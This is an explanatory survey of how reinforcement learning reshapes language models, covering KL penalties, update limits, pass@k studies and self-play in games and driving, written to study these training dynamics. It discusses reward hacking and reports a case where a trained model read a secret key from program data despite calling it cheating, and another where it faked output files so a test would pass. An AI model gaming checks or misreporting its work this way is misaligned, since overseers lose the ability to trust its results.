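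A compromise is to keep the KL penalty but apply it only where the reward seems unreliable. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate images. In its experiments, ordinary training that rewarded only readable text produced noisy, blurred pictures with readable text on them. GARDO compares each image's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other reward models, and penalizes only the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks unusually high by comparison. This prevented reward hacking in the paper's experiments while leaving the model freer to explore.

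He and colleagues also periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress, but each replacement lets the model move further from its starting point. Comparing reward models also can't reveal an error they all share, so a harmful output that they all overrate would escape the penalty.

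## How language models stay near their starting point without a penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models and agents with no KL penalty toward the starting model. The trained models still tend to stay fairly close to the starting model, mainly because a model can only learn from answers it already gives some of the time.

### Dropping the penalty

The developers of GLM-5, a large open model, removed the KL term from their reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). Lambert reports that Moonshot AI also used no KL penalty for its Kimi K2 and K3 models. Both are very large, with 1 trillion parameters (*Kimi K2*, 2025) and 2.8 trillion (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

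In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Their training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. In an early version of the paper, they report that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. They give no figures for either effect, and their final recipe uses no KL penalty.

Lambert, who is also an author of "Tmax", gives two reasons for the trend. Verifiable rewards are much harder to overoptimize than reward models, so there is less need for a penalty. Agents have also brought a different problem, because small mismatches between generating answers and training on them add up over long tasks. Developers usually use separate programs for the two steps, and these compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Some answers also come from an older version of the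 model. In the terminal experiments, training became less stable once a task took more than ten turns, but not in pilot runs with fewer than five.

### Limits on each update

Developers who drop the KL penalty usually still limit how much each update can change the policy. This limit applies to change from the policy that generated the latest samples, whereas the usual KL penalty applies to change from the starting model.

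GLM-5's training objective, for example, stops raising the probability of a token in a successful answer once that probability is 1.28 times what it was when the model wrote the answer. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to about 1.28% in one update. The next update starts from the new value, so 19 updates that each raise the probability by the full 28% would make the token nearly certain. By comparison, Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps.

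A newer rule limits the difference between a token's probability in training and its probability when the model sampled it, rather than the ratio. It ignores the token if the two differ by more than about 0.1, so a token with a 1% probability could rise to about 11% before the limit applies. Lambert explains that ratios are very noisy for rare tokens, so a limit on ratios discards many harmless ones. But the newer rule also allows much larger relative changes in rare behavior.

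Kimi K2 is a less clear case than Lambert's description suggests. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyze a simplified form of its training method, which adjusts the policy until, for each sampled answer,

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{recent}}(y \mid x)} \approx r(x,y) - \bar r(x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for that prompt. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that earns 1 when the average is 0.2 should become $e^{0.8} = 2.2$ times as likely. This has the same effect as a KL penalty toward the most recent policy. There is no fixed reference, but each round has a temporary one.

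A temporary reference gives much less protection against rare harmful outputs, because repeated rounds act like a smaller $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and a fixed reference, the probability of the one-in-a-million harmful output from the earlier example never rises above 2.7 in a million. If the reference moves to the latest policy after every round and each round reaches its optimum, the probability is 2.2% after ten rounds and 99.8% after twenty.

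GLM-5's developers also reintroduce a kind of reference model at the end of training. Training on one goal after another had eroded earlier skills, so in the last stage they replace the reward with $\ln(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi)$, where the teachers are the final models from earlier stages. The average of this quantity over the model's own answers is the negative KL divergence from the teacher, so the last stage trains on a KL penalty alone. The penalty pulls the model toward versions that have already been fine-tuned, and in most cases also trained with reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't undo a bad habit that those versions share.

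### Why sampling acts as an anchor

In on-policy training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. GLM-5's developers use groups of 32. They calculate each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in 32 succeeds, it gets a weight of 5.57 and each of the others gets −0.18. If none succeeds, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. A behavior that never appears in the model's answers therefore gets no direct reinforcement, however high its reward would be. It can still become more likely indirectly, because training a neural network on one behavior often makes similar ones more likely.

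The terminal models trained on 256 answers per step. At that rate, a run of 2,500 steps uses 640,000 samples. If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{640{,}000} \approx 47\%.$$

For a behavior with a probability of one in a billion, the chance is only 0.06%.

These figures assume that the probabilities stay the same, but a behavior becomes more likely once it earns a reward. If one success makes the one-in-a-million behavior ten times as likely, the chance that it appears in another 640,000 samples is 99.8%. Sampling delays the discovery of a rare behavior, but it doesn't limit how common the behavior can become afterward, as a strong enough KL penalty would.

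Training can also make a behavior more likely before the model has ever tried it. Suppose the one-in-a-billion behavior takes two moves. The model makes the first once in a thousand attempts, and follows it with the second once in a million times. If the first move earns some reward by itself, training may lead the model to make it on nearly every attempt. The whole behavior then has a probability of about one in a million, and its chance of appearing at least once in 640,000 samples rises from 0.06% to 47%.

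All of this applies equally to a brilliant proof and to a way of deceiving the grader. The effect of training on either one depends on how often the model produces it and whether it earns a reward.

The model can also drift away from good behavior it started with. Suppose it gives a bad answer 30% of the time, a decent one 65% of the time and the best one 5% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. One step of the simplest policy-gradient method, with a learning rate of 1 on the model's three scores, raises the average reward from 0.635 to 0.696. But the probability of the best answer falls from 5.0% to 4.8%, because the decent answer is more common, so it gets more reinforcement.

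Huang and colleagues use the term "coverage collapse" for the extreme form of this. They construct a problem where the base model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time. During training, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of that answer becomes exponentially small, and the model needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't help, because it has to be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty raises the probability of the best answer only once that probability is close to zero. A strong penalty toward a reference that moves with the policy avoids the problem, because it keeps the change in each round small but still allows a large change over many rounds. A moving reference can therefore help the model keep its best answers, even though it protects poorly against rare harmful outputs.

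### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy answers that someone else provides. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

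Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left older ones nearly unchanged. The older skills tested included general knowledge and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost many of the old skills, especially after training on math.

To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task on which they could train a network to completion many times. A small network first learned to recognize pictures of both clothes and handwritten digits. It then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones, and any answer of the right parity counted as correct. A simple curve based on the divergence $D(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{new})$, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes ($R^2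 = 0.96$). The total change in the network's weights accounted for only 34%. For the language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The divergence in this result compares the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty, so it measures lost skills well but new dangerous behavior poorly.

Two further experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the training algorithm:

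- On the chemistry questions, the researchers compared four methods. The two that trained on the model's own answers forgot less and moved less. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference.
- In the toy task, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's own habits. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did.

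The theory explains why training a model on its own answers keeps it close to the original. Suppose the original network, shown a picture of an even digit, answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and "7" 50% of the time. If we keep only the correct answers, the even ones, 80% are "4" and 20% are "8". A policy with these probabilities is always right and is only 0.69 nats from the original. A teacher that always gives the label "8" also produces a policy that is always right, but that policy is 2.30 nats from the original.

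This holds in general for rewards of 0 or 1. If the original policy $\pi_0$ succeeds with probability $P$, and $\pi_{\text{correct}}$ is the same policy with its failures removed, then any policy $\pi$ that always succeeds satisfies

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln\frac{1}{P} + D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{correct}}).$$

The last term is zero only when $\pi = \pi_{\text{correct}}$, so removing the failures gives the closest perfect policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy available to the model, under conditions that real neural networks may not meet. One condition is that the set of possible policies is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

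The closest solution isn't always the one developers want. If the model solves a problem correctly 1% of the time and finds a hack once in a million attempts, the hack makes up only one in 10,000 of its successes, and the closest perfect policy rarely uses it. If the problem is so hard that the model solves it correctly only once in a billion attempts, the same hack makes up 99.9% of its successes, and the closest perfect policy uses it almost every time.

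The language models in these experiments were also small. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, or why a larger divergence on the new task damages old skills.

### Training changes few token choices

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, examined where in an answer training changes a model's next-token probabilities. They compared a base model with 32 billion parameters to two versions of it that other teams had trained on verifiable rewards. One team used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a loose limit on each update, and the other used a more restrictive recipe called SimpleRL. Each trained model wrote answers to problems from a math competition, and the researchers compared its probabilities with the base model's at every position. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for DAPO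 and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed them at many more positions.

Even where the two models differed noticeably, training had mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely under the base model. The DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model.

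The few changes matter a lot, though. In one test, the base model generated each answer, except that the trained model supplied the token at some of the positions where the two differed noticeably. A second test swapped their roles. The table shows roughly how many tokens per answer had to change to transfer the benefit of training in the first test or remove it in the second.

| Who writes | Who chooses the swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Share of the answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
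|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 | 5% | 26% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 45% | under 8.5% |

The trained model still behaves meaningfully differently from the base model. The base model's substitute tokens mostly looked reasonable, yet they ruined the solutions. Modest changes at single positions can also add up to an answer that the base model would almost never write, even though every token in it looks ordinary, as in the earlier example of a harmful output that depends on 20 tokens.

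### The cost of finding what the base model rarely does

A cleverer algorithm might avoid depending on lucky samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show to what extent this is possible. They measure data use by $T_{\text{data}}$, the number of answers whose reward the algorithm has to look up, and computation by $T_{\text{comp}}$, the number of answers it has to draw from the model.

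They measure coverage by the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any answer:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. A large $C$ means that the base model rarely gives an answer that the best policy needs. Ignoring constants, the two costs are

$$T_{\text{data}} \lesssim \frac{d^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad T_{\text{comp}} \gtrsim \min\{C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\},$$

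where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss compared with the best policy, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The first formula is what the best data-efficient algorithm needs, and it doesn't contain $C$. The second is a minimum for every algorithm, however clever.

The data and computation requirements differ because judging an answer can be much easier than finding one. In this setting, an answer's features determine how much a good policy should favor it, so a modest number of well-chosen examples can be enough to learn which features matter. But the algorithm still has to produce an answer with those features, and it can only do so by sampling from the base model or a modified version of it. In the one-in-a-million example with rewards from 0 to 1, it needs at least on the order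 of 22,000 samples for $\beta = 0.1$ and a million for $\beta = 0.05$. The ordinary methods that Foster and colleagues consider do worse because they look up a reward for every answer they draw, so the number of rewards they need also grows with $C$.

The lower bound describes the worst case for a simple model, which corresponds to a language model in which training changes only the last layer. An algorithm can do better if it can explore one token at a time and estimate the value of an unfinished answer. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the computation it needs depends on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. In the ten-step task, for example, a random agent often finds the right action at a single step but almost never at all ten. Feedback on partial progress therefore makes rare plans easier to find, whether useful or harmful, so the rarity of harmful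 plans gives less protection.

### Ordinary steps toward a harmful plan

In a well-known thought experiment, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine blows up the building to get her out. According to an argument made in a 2025 online forum discussion, modern reinforcement learning makes solutions like this unlikely. Training shifts probability from worse actions to better ones among those the model has tried, and each update changes the policy only slightly. A model trained this way will probably carry the mother out through the front door. It would use explosives only if similar strategies had worked for it before. Even under this argument, some risk may remain, and small changes in actions can still cause large changes in outcomes.

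One participant in the same discussion replied that a KL penalty mostly works at the level of sentences, so it keeps the model from writing gibberish but does little to restrict its long-term plans. A model could still write long, elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating.

The argument is convincing for solutions that are bizarre and rare. If the base model would blow up the building once in a billion attempts, training will probably never find that solution unless something makes it more likely along the way. But many harmful plans aren't bizarre. People have written a lot about cheating on tests, hiding mistakes and misleading inspectors, so a model trained on their writing may produce such plans fairly often. Each step of such a plan can be as ordinary as the tokens that training promoted in Meng and colleagues' study. Limiting the size of each update doesn't prevent training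 from reinforcing these plans, because it can raise their probability a little at a time.

Ivison and colleagues describe two cases that fit the reply. In a light check of their 9-billion-parameter model after training, they found that it had solved a code-breaking task by reading the secret key from the program's internal data. The model wrote that this was cheating and that it needed to fix the problem, but then noted that the instructions didn't forbid reading the key and submitted the solution. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand, reasoning that the test probably checked only the final state. Both attempts scored zero. These cases show that a model can reason its way to a hack in fluent English, but they don't show that training caused the cheating, because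 the researchers don't say whether the model behaved this way before reinforcement learning.

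## Does starting from human behavior limit discovery?

Methods that make an agent less likely to find disastrous actions may also make it less likely to discover useful new ones. This limitation is easiest to see in games and simulators, where researchers have trained agents both with and without human data.

### Go, StarCraft and Minecraft

The Go program AlphaGo learned from people first. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of it through self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. During a match, AlphaGo also searched ahead, using a network to choose which moves to examine.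 The search worked better with the original network than with the stronger copy. The researchers' explanation was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

Training first on human games didn't stop AlphaGo from finding moves that people would almost never play. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that its model of human play had assigned a probability of about one in 10,000.

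AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a second network with the same design on human games. This network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training.

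That experiment compares self-play with imitation alone. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. This result shows that human data was unnecessary in Go, but it only suggests that the data was a handicap, because the two programs differed in more than their starting points.

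Human data was a large advantage in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a player has an enormous number of possible actions at every moment, sees only part of the map and may wait many minutes to learn whether a plan worked. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained their agent, AlphaStar, on 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning took it above 99.8%. In a test without the human data, the agent performed far worse than even the policy trained only to imitate people. The full version kept a KL penalty for diverging from the imitation policy throughout training, and rewarded the agent for following opening strategies sampled from human games. Both measures kept its play varied, since self-play tends to settle on a few strategies.

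In Minecraft, the agent in "Video PreTraining" earned almost no reward when it started from random behavior, but DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds with no human data. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns to predict the results of its actions and practices inside those predictions. Across 40 runs, the first diamond appeared after 29 million steps, or about 17 days of continuous play. But its version of the game removed the part of the search where demonstrations helped most. It offered crafting as single commands and made blocks break much faster, so an untrained agent never had to hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row.

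### Driving without human examples

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight GPUs, and training covered 1.6 billion kilometers. The policy had the best results so far on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

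Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) instead used human driving data in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They cloned a policy from about 30 minutes of human driving and added a small penalty for departing from it during self-play. Their agents reached their goals in 93% of cases, left the road in 3.5% and collided in 3%, and they drove more like people than agents trained without the penalty. These figures come from a different simulator with different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with Gigaflow's.

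Staying near human driving matters because other drivers rely on conventions. Whether an action is safe on the road depends on what other drivers expect, whereas a winning move in Go wins against any opponent. Two groups of agents could each learn to drive safely among themselves, one on the left and one on the right, and crash when they met. Gigaflow's engineers instead supplied much of the knowledge of these conventions through road maps and penalties for collisions, leaving the lane and running red lights.

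All the successes without human data depended on failures being harmless. One side lost in each of the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Even if Gigaflow's simulated cars had averaged only one crash every 1,000 kilometers, they would have crashed 1.6 million times during training. The simulators also had to be accurate enough for the learned behavior to work outside them, which is trivial for Go but difficult for traffic.

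### The case that training mainly sharpens

Language models have no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero. A model that picked each token uniformly at random from 50,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts, so it has to train on some text first. Researchers therefore argue about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it learned from that text, or only makes it produce its existing good answers more often.

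They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large $k$ measures what the model can solve at least occasionally. The two can move in opposite directions. The table shows an invented test with two problems.

| Model | Success rate, easier problem | Success rate, harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
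|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, in math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of them with 128 attempts than its trained version did. In the study's own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

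The base model could solve nearly every competition problem that the trained model could. It also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, though that check used only two problems. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Making the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's didn't close the gap.

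Yue and colleagues also tried a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, even though a pull toward the base model might be expected to preserve its range. Distillation, which trains a model to copy the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested. This suggests the model needs information its own samples don't contain.

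Average scores can hide which questions a model gains or loses the ability to solve. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models question by question, mostly with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each, and counted a question as solved if any attempt passed.

| Trained model | Both models solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
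| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion (math only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these gains and losses are luck, because a model that succeeds once in several thousand attempts can succeed in one test and fail in the next. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and all eight trained models in the study lost more than they gained, though the difference was small for the larger ones.

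On individual puzzles, a model can become much more reliable without solving any new problems. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL (an earlier version of the first model in the table) was right 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every problem. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and its starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached 30% and the starting model reached 40%.

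Wu and colleagues also found that training made ProRL's choice of tokens more random on average, while its final answers became much less varied. Developers who track only token-level randomness could therefore miss a loss of variety in the answers.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

Sampling cannot show that an answer is outside a language model's support, because the model gives every text a nonzero probability. If $n$ attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about $3/n$, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.04% for 8,192. Such failures therefore cannot establish that training created an ability from nothing, or that training can never do so.

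Allowing many attempts can also exaggerate what a base model can do. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one 64% of the time in 1,024 attempts and almost always in 8,192. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 out of 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and for 5 out of 6 of the hardest AIME problems it solved, with one further case unclear. They also found that the base model moved ahead after many attempts in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass all the tests. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain their main result, but it makes comparisons at many thousands of attempts less reliable.

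A high pass@k is also useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. A correct answer among 2,048 is nearly as good as a correct first answer when a proof checker can pick it out, but medical advice has no comparable checker.

### The case that training expands

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon and looked mostly at math, which base models have already been heavily trained on. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. On some puzzles, the starting model never succeeded in any of its attempts, while the trained model succeeded every time.

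The question-by-question results partly confirm this. ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tested. Of the 48 questions the second version newly solved, 39 were outside math. Long training can evidently enable a model to solve some new problems, most often in areas where the base model had little practice, but it loses the ability to solve a larger number elsewhere.

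In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model to apply each one separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then enabled the model to apply longer chains it had never trained on, while training it to copy correct answers to the same problems did not.

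If a task takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the task with probability $0.3^5 = 0.24\%$. It would then have a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts in a test, which would make the task look impossible. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the success rate on the whole task to 17%.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with four invented rule systems, including a coded navigation system and a set of knitting instructions. They trained models from three families only on single-step problems, 12,800 in all, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Their average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems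 closely followed the product of the accuracies on their steps.

These results make sharpening and expansion look less like strict alternatives. Training only made single steps more reliable, which is sharpening, but whole problems became solvable in practice, which is expansion. Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had already mastered, though this mostly didn't happen with Qwen models.

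To get a training signal from problems on which every attempt fails, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplied some of the missing answers. Each of their three rounds had three stages:

1. The researchers drew 256 answers to each training problem to find out which ones the model could barely solve or just failed to solve.
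2. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems.
3. They ran reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to include many hard ones, but also enough solvable ones to provide a reward.

Across five models and three math tests, the training method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's failures separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved. After training with the method, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved.

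The gain doesn't come from exploration alone, because a teacher wrote some of the solutions. The starting scores also look too low. One of the models, DeepSeek's with 8 billion parameters, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, although its developers report 86%. Something in the test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, was holding it back, so some of the improvement may just be learning to work within that setup.

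### How a new strategy emerges

Nobody can search all of a large model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether a strategy is new. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle. The puzzle's rules replace short strings with single letters (for example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a"). Each step in the pretraining data applied only one rule, once, though there were often several steps in a row.

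The researchers then gave the model long strings to reduce to a target letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems could not be solved within that limit by applying one rule at a time. The model was rewarded only for reaching the target in the right format. The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none at the two highest levels of difficulty. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels with 16 attempts.

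The model did so by inventing shortcuts. Early in training, most of its successful solutions applied the original rules one at a time. Later it combined rules, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a", and reused these shortcuts on new problems. Later still, it applied independent rules at the same time.

A comparison method that trained on the model's successful answers also found shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. Because the reward checked only the format and the final letter, a solution with an invalid step could still succeed, and copying that solution reinforced the error. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. Suppose the model writes $G$ answers to a problem and $n$ of them succeed. If some kind of step appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures, training pushes its probability up or down in proportion to

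$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and nine failures. The step's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, so reinforcement learning makes it rarer, while copying the successes makes it more common. Reinforcement learning would not discourage the step if it appeared in a larger share of successes than failures.

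When the pretraining data rarely showed several reductions in a row, the model never reliably learned shortcuts, even if the data contained as many reductions overall. In this experiment, the pretraining data still determined which discoveries the model could make, although the data contained none of them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it single simplification steps. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems with 16 attempts on four levels of problems too long to solve one step at a time. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of 9 circuits. In both experiments, the problems were difficult because of the length limit, so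 reinforcement learning led to faster methods for problems that the starting model might have solved with a higher limit.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines where a trained model's advantage comes from and whether it has to come with a loss of variety. Meng and colleagues had already shown that swapping a few tokens can transfer most of the benefit of training. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer, but the trained model supplies the token wherever the two disagree about the most likely next one, which is at about 4% of positions. The table shows results on 120 AIME problems.

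| Who writes the answer | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The hybrid kept nearly all of the accuracy and, with 256 attempts, solved more problems than the trained model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So the trained model's better choices don't require its narrower range of answers, at least if one can run both models for every token.

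They also tested literal sharpening, which makes the base model's likely answers more likely without training. On an easier math test, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. It brought no consistent improvement on the AIME problems, though the limit on answer length may have hurt its results. Imitating the trained model's style didn't help much either. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered about a third of the gain from training, but forcing it to write "Wait" at preset types of positions cut its accuracy by more than half. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right token for the context.

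### Does fine-tuning cause the narrowing?

Most developers fine-tune a model on written solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that this intermediate stage causes the narrowing that others attribute to reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality math, and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies in several ways:

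- Direct reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers and, to a small extent, the right format.
- Fine-tuning used one written solution per problem, or in some runs all of the roughly 23 available.
- The standard sequence used fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second.
- A combined method averaged an update from each at every step.

On grade-school math, direct reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the standard sequence with one solution per problem, without training on those written solutions.

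In the standard sequence, fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, constrains exploration. They suggest a model that has already seen solutions to the training problems refines those solutions instead of looking for new ones.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Fine-tuning raised pass@32, so it didn't narrow the model's range. With all 23 solutions per problem, fine-tuning alone reached a higher pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning. With one solution per problem, the standard sequence and direct reinforcement learning ended at about the same pass@32. Fine-tuning may have already supplied most of the variety that reinforcement learning would otherwise have had to find.

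Other results don't fit the stronger conclusion. In math, Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to base models without fine-tuning them first, and still found narrowing. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same data, once with fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning maintained or widened the model's range on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On one of those four, pass@256 was 63% for the base model, 67% after fine-tuning and 55% after reinforcement learning.

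Two differences may explain the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues sampled at most 32 answers per problem, and base models often overtake their further-trained versions only with more samples. Bansal and colleagues also started with a very weak model, so almost any successful training would widen the range of problems it could solve. The base models in the other studies were trained on far more text, probably including many worked solutions, and may have behaved more like models that were already fine-tuned.

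Direct reinforcement learning also had limits in the experiment. Some runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the main results exclude them. Direct reinforcement learning did worse than the standard sequence on harder competition problems. Quadrupling the model's size didn't increase the benefit of reinforcement learning on those problems, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical human text to the pretraining did, by making exploration more productive.

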